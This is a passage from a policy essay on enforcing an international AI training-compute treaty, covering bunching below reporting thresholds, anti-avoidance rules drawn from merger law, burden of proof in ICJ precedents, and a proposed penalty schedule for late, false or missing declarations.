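Every merger filing also triggers a waiting period, so the 90% difference in enforcement comes from notice and delay together, and the studies do not show what notice achieves alone. A declaration that lets a run start immediately might have a smaller effect. A compute treaty could copy the American arrangement by requiring a short wait, after which the developer may proceed unless the authority objects. Thirty days would be long for a 16-day run, but the three weeks in the sample declaration would give officials time to ask questions. Delay may matter even more for AI than for mergers,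 because a court can try to separate two merged companies, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The comparison is weaker for small runs. Merger law has no numerical cap, so even a $10 billion deal can be lawful. A $4 million deal can be illegal if it creates a local monopoly, for example by combining a town's only two clinics, so a threshold based on value will always exempt some illegal mergers. Under a compute treaty, the reporting threshold and the cap both measure FLOP. A run that is truly below 10^22 FLOP cannot break a cap of 10^24 by itself, so missing one is much less serious than missing a small illegal merger.

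Developers also have less to gain from each small run than companies have from each small merger. A company that buys one competing clinic can profit from weaker competition straight away, even if it never buys another, whereas a developer that trains one small model gets something that anyone else may lawfully train. Hiding small runs becomes worthwhile mainly when the developer can combine them into a larger one, or when better training methods let a run below the reporting threshold produce a model that matches one trained at the cap.

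## Detecting and deterring runs sized or split to avoid declaration

A developer can avoid declaring a training run by training a smaller model, understating the compute it used, or splitting the run into parts that each stay below the reporting threshold. Training a smaller model is lawful and harmless because the run really is small, but understating compute or splitting a run defeats the purpose of a declaration band. All three can produce the same statistical pattern, an unusual number of runs just below the threshold.

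### Measuring an excess below a threshold

Economists measure such an excess with the bunching method, which compares the sizes people report with the sizes they would have reported without a threshold. They first used it to study taxes and have since applied it in other fields, according to Kleven's (2016) review, *Bunching*.

Suppose an authority has records of every run close to a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It sorts the runs into narrow size ranges, sets aside the ranges next to the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the number of runs in each remaining range. The curve gives an expected number of runs for the excluded ranges.

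| Training compute (10^22 FLOP) | Runs expected | Runs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7–0.8 | 58 | 57 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 51 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 46 | 66 |
| 1.0–1.1 | 41 | 21 |
| 1.1–1.2 | 38 | 38 |
| 1.2–1.3 | 35 | 36 |

In this invented example, there are 20 more runs than expected just below the threshold and 20 fewer just above it, so developers seem to have moved about 20 runs from above the threshold to below it. At 46 runs per range, 20 runs would normally fill a little under half a range, or 0.04 × 10^22 FLOP. If every developer near the threshold reacted to it, the runs they moved would otherwise have exceeded it by at most about 4%. If only some reacted, those developers must have made larger cuts.

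The result depends on how many ranges the analyst sets aside. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, set the lower edge where the number of cases began to rise below the threshold, then moved the upper edge outwards until the shortage above the threshold matched the excess below it. This method assumes that a threshold changes the size of cases but does not prevent any. If a duty to declare led some developers to cancel their runs, the shortage would be larger than the excess.

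### Spanish companies and closer tax monitoring

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez studied a special tax office in Spain that monitors companies with annual revenue above €6 million. Companies on either side of that threshold pay the same tax rates and file the same forms, but the special office has more auditors per company, and its auditors are more experienced. Their data cover 285,570 companies with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

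Many companies reported revenue just below the threshold. Companies that would otherwise have been just above it reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. That average includes companies that did not react, and those that did reduced their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000.

No similar excess of companies appeared below another revenue threshold, under which the corporate tax rate was five percentage points lower. Spanish companies apparently cared more about avoiding auditors than about paying a lower tax rate. A treaty authority should therefore expect some bunching below its inspection threshold even if inspections cost developers very little.

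To find out whether companies had cut production or underreported their revenue, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at costs as a share of reported revenue. A company that holds back production is usually more efficient than others of the same size, so it spends a smaller share of its revenue on materials and wages. If a company hides sales but reports its true costs, both shares look larger. The table shows how each behaviour should change the two shares as revenue crosses the line from below.

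| How companies stay below the line | Materials as a share of revenue | Wages as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| They produce less | Rises | Rises |
| They hide revenue | Falls | Falls |
| They hide revenue, overstate materials and understate wages | Falls | Rises |
| What the data show | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The pattern fits false reporting of both revenue and costs. Real shrinking alone could not have produced it, though the pattern does not prove that every company cheated. Some companies may also have split into several legal entities, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

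Bunching was strongest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses. In metal manufacturing and transport, for example, the average cut was between €110,000 and €150,000, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Business customers record what they buy, so an extra auditor can catch a manufacturer's false figure more easily than a restaurant's. The amount of bunching therefore doesn't show which industry cheats more. For the same reason, developers that rent chips from a cloud provider, which keeps billing records, might bunch more than developers that own their chips, but an authority should not conclude that the owners are more honest.

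### French companies that stop at 49 employees

French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly those of about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it spiked at 49 employees, dropped sharply at 50, and was lower than expected at all larger sizes. The paper estimated that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that they reduce national output by about 3.4% if wages cannot fall freely.

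This calculation assumes that the companies at 49 employees were really that small. Garicano and colleagues argued that workers with contracts and pension rights are hard to hide, and noted that France employed 2,190 inspectors to check compliance. Annual hours per worker also rose just below the threshold, from about 1,650 to 1,710, which suggests that some companies worked their staff longer instead of hiring. The drop at 50 also appeared among companies that belonged to no larger group, so splitting into subsidiaries could not explain all of it. The drop was smaller when the analysis combined subsidiaries under their common owner, so some groups may have split to stay below 50 employees.

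Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, reached a different conclusion. The tax records contained the number of employees each employer chose to declare. When the researchers recalculated that number from payroll records, using the same definition of company size, the spike at 49 disappeared.

The share of companies that declared fewer employees than their payroll showed rose from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Leaving out one employee became more common at exactly 50 employees, leaving out two at 51, and so on. Honest mistakes or confusion about definitions would not follow the threshold so closely.

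Under-reporting headcount carried little risk. A wrong headcount on a tax return brought no tax penalty, although errors in payroll records could bring heavy fines. Unions and staff could usually see only the declared number. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, even though the law depended on actual size. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) concludes that earlier studies may have overstated the cost of the rules because they assumed that companies complied.

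The disagreement about cost is unresolved. Garicano and colleagues also tried payroll data and obtained similar estimates, because their method relies mainly on the shortage of companies at all sizes above 50. The payroll comparison is more convincing about the spike itself, since it compares two figures for the same company. The French state already had the payroll records but did not use them to enforce the labour rules. A compute authority would need to check declarations against chip-use records routinely, and to penalise a false figure whether or not it hides a breach of the cap.

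### Looking for an excess among training runs

An authority that relies on declarations can detect bunching below the reporting threshold only as a shortage of runs just above it, because developers do not declare the runs below. Suppose developers declare 800 runs a year, the low end of the earlier estimate, between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and the runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 33 should be between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. If the authority received only 15 declarations in that range, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

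The authority could not tell from a shortage alone whether developers had trained smaller models or hidden larger ones. To find out, it needs data from outside the declaration system, such as cloud bills or the chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose. Even those records would be incomplete, because the small clusters that their draft exempts can train models using more than 10^22 FLOP.

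Analysts can see an excess of runs just below the cap because those runs are declared. Such an excess is predictable, since training right up to the limit is lawful. Because there are no lawful runs above the cap, analysts cannot fit a curve to both sides or check whether a shortage above matches the excess below.

The French comparison would be more useful near the cap. Analysts would sort runs by the compute recorded in chip records and check how often developers declared less. If the chip total is higher because of repeated calculations, under-declaration should appear in runs of all sizes. If it suddenly becomes more common where chip records pass 10^24 FLOP, some developers are probably adjusting their figures.

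There will often be too few runs near a cap to draw firm conclusions. If 450 runs a year are declared between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, spread in the same way, about 6 should be within 3% of the cap. Suppose the authority finds 12. Under a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of independent events, the chance of 12 or more is about 2%.

That is strong evidence only if the expected number is right. If the true expected number is 8, the chance of finding 12 or more is 11%. If the authority checks ten groups of runs, each with 6 expected, the chance that at least one group has 12 or more is 18%. A single developer could also cause the excess by training several versions of one model, because those runs would not be independent.

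In a larger sample, a proportionally smaller excess is just as informative. With 60 runs expected, finding 77, or 28% more, is about as unlikely as finding 12 with 6 expected. The authority could get a larger sample by combining several years of data, provided that the threshold and counting rules stayed the same. If it changed the threshold each year, it could check whether the excess moved too, as it did for mergers. Even a clear excess would justify only examining the runs, not accusing any developer, because about half of those 12 runs would have been there anyway and the excess does not show which ones.

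Public data are too sparse for a good test for a spike just below the existing thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. So few models above 10^24 FLOP are known that, if they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about one to three would fall within 10% below the EU threshold. The sample at 10^26 FLOP is even smaller. Outside estimates of compute are often wrong by much more than 10%, which would blur any spike. Under the Commission's 30% tolerance, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could also report 0.93 × 10^25.

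### Lawful avoidance and sham structures

Under Rule 801.90 of American merger law, officials must disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" a merger filing, and apply the filing rules to the substance of the deal. The law firm HSF Kramer says that companies may still price a deal just below the filing threshold, even if their only reason is to avoid filing. A deal priced this way really is that small, but a structure that disguises a larger purchase is unlawful.

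The Beazer case of 1992 involved both kinds of behaviour. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, just under the $15 million filing threshold. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions. The filing rules did not cover the partnership, because no partner owned half of it and it had no balance sheet yet. The partnership bought more than $15 million of Koppers shares without filing, and Beazer later acquired the institutions' portion, as arranged in advance. The government called the partnership a device for avoidance, and Beazer paid $760,000 to settle.

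Toshiba sold its medical business to Canon in 2016 and needed the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time for a merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and a set of options, while a newly created company bought the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon then filed for review, received clearance and used the options to take control in December. The agencies argued that Canon had been the real owner since March, because the new company had nothing to gain or lose from the business. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million, a combined penalty of less than 0.1% of the price.

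After that case, FTC staff proposed testing whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. HSF Kramer considers this too simple, because pricing a deal below the threshold would fail the test even though the firm regards it as lawful. The firm instead looks for signs such as a buyer acting as someone else's agent, full payment before clearance, or ownership that changes hands after clearance. The cases it describes all ended in settlements, so the limits of the rule remain uncertain.

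A current dispute concerns a deal between the chip maker NVIDIA and Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. According to HSF Kramer, NVIDIA paid $20 billion in December 2025 for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired Groq's chief executive and main engineers. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion. The companies did not file, because the FTC does not treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset and the filing rules do not cover hiring.

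Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that the companies had chosen this structure to avoid review. HSF Kramer disagrees because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. But HSF Kramer accepts that the rule could apply if a licence were non-exclusive only in name, for example because the seller dissolved afterwards.

The Justice Department is also investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid antitrust review, according to Stanciuc (2026). Citing the New York Times, the Chinese financial journalist 许 wrote in *规避反垄断审查？* that the department had reached no conclusion, and that it could fine Nvidia but was not expected to undo the deal.

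If HSF Kramer is right, an anti-avoidance clause works against arrangements that misdescribe what happened but cannot fill a gap in a definition. If a compute treaty did not count the training of a teacher model, a developer that left that training out of its total would not be misdescribing anything, so the members would have to change the counting rule.

### Adding related runs together

A compute treaty should first define which runs count together, so that most cases don't depend on a developer's motives. It can group runs by model lineage, owner and period. Two runs share a lineage if one starts from parameters that the other produced. A developer would count all its training in one lineage toward the cap, and all the training under one owner in any 12 months toward the reporting threshold.

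Suppose a company trains one model with 0.5 × 10^22 FLOP in March 2027, its subsidiary trains another with 0.4 × 10^22 in September, and the company trains a third with 0.3 × 10^22 in February 2028. Each run is below 10^22 FLOP, and so is the total for each calendar year. But the 12-month total is 1.2 × 10^22, so the company must declare the runs. The definition of an owner should cover subsidiaries and anyone who trains a model on the owner's behalf, much as American officials treated Beazer's partnership as part of Beazer.

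This rule would burden large organisations that do many small runs. A university with 30 research groups that each use 5 × 10^20 FLOP a year would exceed the reporting threshold, even though no single run came close. The university could file one annual list, which might take a few staff days if the groups already keep logs. If the rule exempted runs below 10^20 FLOP (about three days on one H100 at 40% utilisation), the university would not have to list student exercises.

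If a model's lineage total included the original developer's compute, anyone who made a small change to a large public model would exceed the cap. The total should therefore include only training by the same owner since the treaty took effect. The treaty would then need a separate limit on modifying other developers' models, such as the post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Finding what the totals miss

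A substance-over-form clause would cover divided runs that the aggregation rules do not connect. It could read: "If a developer divides or describes its training so as to avoid a declaration, the authority shall apply the thresholds to the training as a whole." The authority would consider who paid for the work, who controls the resulting models, and whether the division had any technical or commercial purpose. The clause would not apply to a developer that plans a single run of 0.95 × 10^22 FLOP and stays within that limit, whatever its reason for choosing that size.

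Honest developers face uncertainty about whether their projects count as one, especially when several organisations share data or staff in a joint project. They may pay for legal advice or declare runs unnecessarily. The authority could reduce this uncertainty by answering developers' questions within five working days, and by keeping to its answer if the developer described the projects accurately.

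Random checks would cover developers that declare nothing. Inspectors would draw names from the chip register and from cloud providers' customer lists, then compare chip-hours with each developer's record of its runs. If there were 5,000 registered clusters and inspectors checked 100 a year, each cluster would have a 2% chance of being checked in a given year. If all 100 checks found nothing, the authority could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of clusters had undeclared runs.

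If each check took two staff days, the average burden would be about 20 minutes per cluster each year. But a small laboratory selected for a check would have to spend the full two days, so the authority might compensate it. Checks could also expose the work of a cloud provider's customers, which is a reason to begin with billing totals and ask for details only if the totals do not match.

Finally, the authority should have the power to call in a small run, which means demanding a full declaration for a particular run below the reporting threshold. It might do this if the finished model performed far better than its compute would suggest, or if one owner had several runs just under the threshold. As with small mergers, the power would be of little use without leads, which chip records and random checks could supply.

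A call-in requires an honest developer to do several days of paperwork and disclose information it had expected to keep private. The authority should give written reasons, let the run continue while it reviews the developer's answer, and have no power to call in a run that ended more than a year ago. Other governments could suggest runs to examine, but the authority should decide which to call in, because otherwise those governments could use call-ins to burden their own companies' competitors.

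Penalties also need to be effective for small runs. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs only about $10,000, so a fine proportional to that cost would deter hardly anyone. A fine based on the developer's revenue, or a temporary ban on using registered clusters, would give a large developer a much stronger reason to declare.

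## Who must prove what after a declaration, and after none

Random checks and call-ins will sometimes show that a developer declared a run late, falsely or not at all. This can happen even when the run stayed well below the cap, so a treaty has to specify how much a missing or faulty declaration helps a government that alleges a breach, and how much an accurate one helps the developer's state.

### Burdens, standards and presumptions

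In the opening case, a foreign government alleges that a run used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer's state replies that it used 0.8 × 10^24. Four legal concepts affect who wins:

- The burden of production is the duty to put forward evidence on a point. The accusing government would normally present its satellite images and calculations first, and the other state might then have to present chip logs.
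- The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing on a point if the evidence leaves it undecided. If the accuser has this burden and the treaty's council cannot decide between the two figures, the council finds no breach.
- The standard of proof is how sure the council must be. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the run exceeded the cap, it would find a breach under a "more likely than not" standard but not under "beyond reasonable doubt".
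- A presumption is a conclusion drawn from a stated fact unless the other side rebuts it. For example, a treaty could presume that a declared total is correct.

"Shifting the burden of proof" through a declaration band could mean shifting the burden of producing evidence or the burden of persuasion. If a state only has to hand over its logs, the accuser still loses when the logs leave it unclear whether the total exceeded the cap, which will often happen when the total is near the cap.

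### The default in international law

Ordinarily, whoever asserts a fact must prove it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides legal disputes between states, applied this rule to a failure to notify in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (ICJ, 2010). The court had to interpret a 1975 treaty under which Uruguay and Argentina managed the river on their border. The treaty required a state to inform a joint commission before authorising a factory that could affect the river. The commission had 30 days for a preliminary assessment. If it saw a risk of significant damage or could not decide, the state had to notify its neighbour, which had 180 days to respond.

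Uruguay authorised one pulp mill in October 2003 and another in February 2005 without giving the commission the required information. Uruguay argued that the companies had told the commission about their plans, but the Court held that information from companies could not replace notice from the state.

Argentina also claimed that the mill Uruguay had allowed to operate was polluting the river. It argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove the mill harmless. *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* describes this reading of precaution, under which whoever proposes an activity must show it will do no harm. The Court replied that precaution might help to interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. But it expected Uruguay to cooperate by providing any evidence it had.

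The judges found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, and by 11 to 3 that it had not broken its duties to protect the river. A court that followed this decision would treat failing to declare a training run and breaching the cap as separate matters. It would not reverse the burden of proof unless the treaty clearly said so.

Some lawyers wanted a closer connection between the two kinds of duty. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma objected in a joint dissent (ICJ 2010) that the majority had drawn inadequate conclusions from the link. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), explains that a procedural failure can sometimes amount to a lack of due diligence, and so breach the duty to prevent harm. It adds that the Court's later decisions have made the position less clear.

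The default rule puts an accuser at a disadvantage when the other state controls all the evidence. The Corfu Channel case (ICJ 1949) concerned two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946. Britain made three alternative claims: that Albania had laid the mines, that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help, or that Albania had at least known about them.

Britain offered no evidence for the first claim. For the second, its witness said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but the Court required more certainty for such a grave charge. The third claim succeeded. The Court said that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof, but that Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because it could not get direct proof. The inferences drawn from that evidence still had to leave no reasonable doubt.

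Albania kept a close watch on the channel. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Albania did not announce or investigate the minefield, even after British ships had found it. The Court treated this silence as a further sign that Albania had known about the mines, but did not infer from it that Albania had laid them.

Silence about a training run may likewise help to show that a state knew of the run, but it is weak evidence of whether the total was 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The inference about knowledge can also be unfair. Judge Zoričić dissented partly on the ground that Albania's new government had no diplomatic experience, so its behaviour proved little. A small state with no AI regulator could make a similar argument.

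The judgment also leaves a gap that a compute treaty should close. Britain refused to produce some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court did not assume that the missing documents would have hurt Britain's case. A state could similarly call its chip logs military secrets. The treaty should require a state that withholds records to offer another way to check the compute total, such as letting inspectors read the logs on site without copying them.

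The accuser also cannot take the evidence without the other state's consent. Britain swept the minefield without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them, and the Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. By the same reasoning, a government could not justify raiding a foreign data centre by saying it needed the logs.

The text also needs to specify the standard of proof. Bills's thesis on the ICJ's practice found that the Court has required "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence for grave allegations and "sufficient" evidence in other cases, and that it adapts the standard to the context. A government that suspects a breach would benefit from separating its claims, as Britain did, because it is easier to show that a developer failed to declare a run than that the run exceeded the cap, and hardest to show that the state deliberately allowed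 it.

### Whether a declaration band shifts the burden

The argument for shifting the burden of proof assumes that the duty to declare was clear and easy to meet, that the developer holds the records, and that nobody can change a forecast filed before the run to fit a later measurement. If all three are true, failure to declare supports an adverse inference against the developer, and an accurate declaration supports a presumption of good faith.

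The larger the run, the clearer the duty to declare it. If the reporting threshold is 10^22 FLOP, a developer whose run used 1.1 × 10^22 may honestly have expected to use 0.9 × 10^22. A run of 0.8 × 10^24 is 80 times the threshold, and no ordinary error explains a failure to declare it. A wide gap between the threshold and the cap therefore makes failing to declare a run near the cap more suspicious. The cost of declaring also matters less for large runs. A week of staff time adds little to the cost of a million-dollar run, but it could cost as much as a small run.

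The developer normally holds the records, though its government may not. Kandala lists three reasons for giving a party the burden of proof: it has access to the information, it wants to change the status quo, or fairness requires it because of differences in resources or power. If the United States accused a small country, the first reason would favour putting the burden on the small country, while the other two would favour putting it on the United States.

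A state's access to records is a good reason to require it to produce them, but a weaker reason to rule against it when the records it produces are honest and do not settle the question. The treaty should also require developers to keep their logs for a fixed period, perhaps three years. A government could not cite its own trade-secret laws to justify withholding them, since the ICJ held that Uruguay could not rely on domestic legislation to justify breaching its treaty duties.

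A developer cannot change a filed forecast after seeing a foreign estimate, but it can file a false one from the start. If it knows that foreign analysts underestimate its utilisation, it can declare a falsely low total that their estimate will appear to confirm.

An accurate filing should create a presumption that the run stayed within its declared range until evidence about that run suggests otherwise. A presumption of good faith would add nothing, because states already receive it whether or not they file. When Argentina asked for a guarantee that Uruguay would not break the treaty again, the Court refused because it had to presume good faith, even though it had just found Uruguay in breach.

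### Four difficult cases

Suppose a developer starts a run on 11 January and declares it a week later because an employee misread the deadline. No government had asked about the run before then. The developer has broken a clear duty, but its records are intact and it had no foreign estimate to tailor its figure to. Its figure should therefore get the same presumption as a timely one, and the developer should be penalized only for the delay.

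If a developer files its declaration the day after its government receives an inquiry, the developer could have chosen the declared figure in response to the accusation. It may still be able to prove the figure from its logs, but the declaration adds no further evidence. The authority should therefore record when each government receives an inquiry and when each declaration arrives.

A run that grows unexpectedly is different, because the developer declared it on time. Under the sample declaration, the developer must report within 24 hours if its forecast rises above 0.88 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that promptly reports a new forecast of 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP should keep its presumption, which then applies to the new range. If it waits for an exact figure, it has filed late. The *Pulp Mills* judgment supports this rule, because it required Uruguay to inform the commission as soon as its plans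 allowed a preliminary assessment, before the full details were available.

If the run ends at 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, reporting it promptly does not make it lawful, but it helps show that the excess was accidental, which should reduce the penalty.

A false declaration justifies the largest shift in the burden of proof. If a developer declares 2,000 chips and inspectors find that it used 3,000, it has corrupted evidence that could have settled the dispute, so it is fair to make its state show that the total stayed below the cap. This should apply only to serious falsehoods, because honest filings often contain mistakes or omissions, as OPCW inspectors have found. A reasonable test is whether the developer knew, or should have known, that the error hid chips or training, or moved the total outside the declared range.

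The argument for shifting the burden is weakest when a state denies that any run took place, because a missing declaration cannot prove that there was a run to declare. The accuser must first identify a cluster and a period, and offer independent evidence of training there, such as power recordings. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, the state could not then simply say that it knew nothing. It would have to explain what the chips were doing, for example with records showing they served users. But it could not be expected to prove that no run took place anywhere in the country.

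### How Iraq had to prove a negative

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to give them up under supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the others without inspectors present, and it kept incomplete records of the destruction. It also denied until 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

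When Iraq later said the weapons no longer existed, inspectors could not reconcile the amounts it had made or imported with the amounts it could show it had destroyed. Scher and colleagues cite the dispute as a precedent for forceful action, because Iraq's failure to comply with inspections led to a bombing campaign in 1998. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 provided that false statements or omissions in a new declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Iraq declared it had no such weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

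Iraq had lied, as others inferred, but it no longer had the weapons they thought it was hiding. The burden of proof did not cause the war by itself, since the invading governments had other motives and relied on faulty intelligence. But Iraq had destroyed the evidence that could have cleared it, and years of false declarations had given others good reason to disbelieve its denials.

A compute treaty can reduce this danger by stopping states from destroying evidence without supervision. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. This is fair because the state can call inspectors before it scraps the chip. The same approach could apply to training logs and saved copies of models. If records are already gone, the authority should accept other evidence, such as interviews and electricity bills, and tell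 the state exactly what remains unexplained.

### Presumptions in existing texts

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members must assume that AI development aims to create superintelligence if it is unauthorised and violates the draft's training limits. This presumption does not help to prove how much compute a run used. In the opening case, the accuser would still have to show that the total exceeded 10^24 FLOP before the presumption applied.

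The wording leaves open whether a state may rebut the assumption and whether "limits" means only the caps. The article on training limits also requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so a government might argue that the assumption covers an unapproved run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

If a state has "credible evidence" that another is violating the agreement in order to develop superintelligence, the draft lets it take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These are meant as a last resort, and measures such as sanctions should normally come first, but the council reviews an attack only after it has begun. A government could therefore bomb a data centre on weaker evidence than the ICJ required from Britain to win a judgment.

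Supporters of this low standard can reply that a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe before anyone had conclusive proof. This is a serious argument for acting early against a run far above the cap, but a much weaker one for a disputed run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, because MIRI deliberately set the cap below the level it considered dangerous. The assumption would be safer if it were rebuttable and applied only to runs well above the cap, or to states that refused to provide records.

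The European Union's presumption has a clearer procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines make the developer responsible for rebutting the presumption. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that a developer challenging a Commission decision must provide evidence that the decision is wrong.

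This presumption infers risk from a known amount of compute. In a dispute near a cap, the amount itself is unknown, so copying the rule would not settle the dispute. A mistake is also less serious in the EU, where a developer may have to run unnecessary tests but no government is accused of breaking a treaty.

The Commission's power to designate an unreported model is more useful. A compute authority could similarly treat an undeclared run as declared and demand all the information the filing should have contained.

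The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for the burden of production. It requires a state that receives a request for clarification to answer within ten days and explain how its information resolves the concern. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask the Executive Council to obtain more information, and the council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the requesting state can request a special session of all members.

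In a challenge inspection, the requesting state must give the information behind its suspicion. The inspected state has "the right and the obligation" to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. It may protect secrets, but if it offers less than full access, it must try to agree with inspectors on another way to establish the facts. The council can vote by a three-quarters majority to stop a frivolous request, with neither state voting, and can consider charging an abusive requester for the inspection. Under the Convention, an unconvincing answer is not proof of a violation.

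A compute treaty would need shorter deadlines. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. Even in five days, the run in the opening case would add about 0.25 × 10^24 FLOP, so an undeclared run should stop until its developer files a declaration.

### Objections to shifting the burden

Developers that declare may face more scrutiny than those that conceal their runs, because a filing shows the authority where to look and a concealed run may never be discovered. A developer that cares only about money is therefore better off staying silent unless penalties are high. If a full declaration costs $5,000 to prepare and a concealed run has a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $250,000 to make declaring worthwhile. For a short notice that costs $200, a penalty above $10,000 is enough. Simple forms for small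 runs therefore help enforcement as well as saving work. The treaty can also protect declarers by requiring new evidence before anyone reopens a question that inspectors have settled.

A declaration can also serve as cover. A developer could declare 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP and use the filing to explain its chips and electricity use while it trained to 1.2 × 10^24. Iraq's partial declarations show that a government can disclose one part of a programme to hide another. The presumption should therefore never prevent an inspection or a random check.

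Failure to declare a run makes it more likely that the run exceeded the cap, but does not prove it. Suppose there are 1,000 lawful runs above the reporting threshold and 10 that exceed the cap. If developers carelessly fail to declare 5% of the lawful runs, and also leave 9 of the 10 unlawful ones undeclared, then 9 of the 59 undeclared runs exceeded the cap. An undeclared run therefore has about a 15% chance of being a breach, compared with about 1% for all runs, which justifies an investigation but not a finding of guilt.

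The number of chips a developer had may rule out a breach. A developer with only 100 H100s for 30 days could not have reached a cap of 10^24 FLOP, even if its failure to declare looks suspicious.

Powerful states may reject any presumption against themselves. The United States and China control the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so a formal finding against either country appears to require its agreement. Each could also block a challenge inspection on its territory. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a majority of its larger council approve an inspection, which is formally stronger but gives the great powers more reason not to join.

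A duty to produce evidence is easier for states to accept than the burden of persuasion, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members have shown. If negotiators can agree only on that duty, they should adopt it and leave that burden with the accuser.

### A proposed allocation

A late or missing filing should shift only the burden of production, which is the duty to provide evidence. The burden of persuasion, which is the duty to prove the case, should shift when a developer or its state falsifies, destroys or withholds the records and independent evidence also shows that the run could have exceeded the cap. The council could order a state to produce records if it had reasonable suspicion, and could find that a run exceeded the cap if this was more likely than not. A charge that a government deliberately broke the treaty should require much greater certainty.

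Failure to file a declaration also needs its own penalty, because a public finding of breach would hardly deter a developer. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina wanted the mill dismantled and compensation for its losses, but the ICJ ordered neither. It held that publicly finding Uruguay in breach of the procedural rules was a sufficient remedy.

The penalties in the table apply even if the run was far below the cap, and any penalty for exceeding the cap would be added to them. The penalties in the table should rise with the seriousness of the failure, so that a developer that has missed the deadline still has a reason to come forward. Developers would pay them, and a state would be in breach if it knew of a failure and did not report it.

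| Filing | Who must produce evidence | If the total remains uncertain | Penalty for the filing failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and on time | The accuser gives specific evidence about the run; the state then opens the logs to inspectors | No breach; the declared range stands | None |
| Late, but before any inquiry | As for a timely filing, and the developer explains the delay | No breach; the declared range stands | A fee for each day of delay |
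| Late, after an inquiry | The state produces the logs first; the declared figure has no presumption | No breach if the records are complete | A larger fine |
| Seriously false | The state reconstructs the total from original records | Breach, if independent evidence shows that the run could have exceeded the cap | A fine based on revenue and a temporary ban from registered clusters |
| Missing, and the state admits the run | The state supplies everything the declaration should have contained | No breach if the records are complete; if the state withholds or has destroyed them, the rule for false filings applies | A fine based on revenue |
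| Missing, and the state denies the run | The accuser identifies the cluster and dates and gives evidence of training; the state then accounts for the chips' use | No breach, unless the state withholds or has destroyed the records and independent evidence shows a run that could have exceeded the cap | None unless the council finds that a run took place; then as for a false filing |

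## Working through a disputed run, with and without a band

Suppose the run in the opening case takes place from 11 to 27 January 2027 on 2,000 H100s, under a treaty that caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP. The developer says the run used 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A foreign government estimates 1.1 × 10^24, with an uncertainty factor of 1.5. To simplify the arithmetic, we can use units of 10^24 FLOP, so the cap is 1 and the two figures are 0.8 and 1.1.

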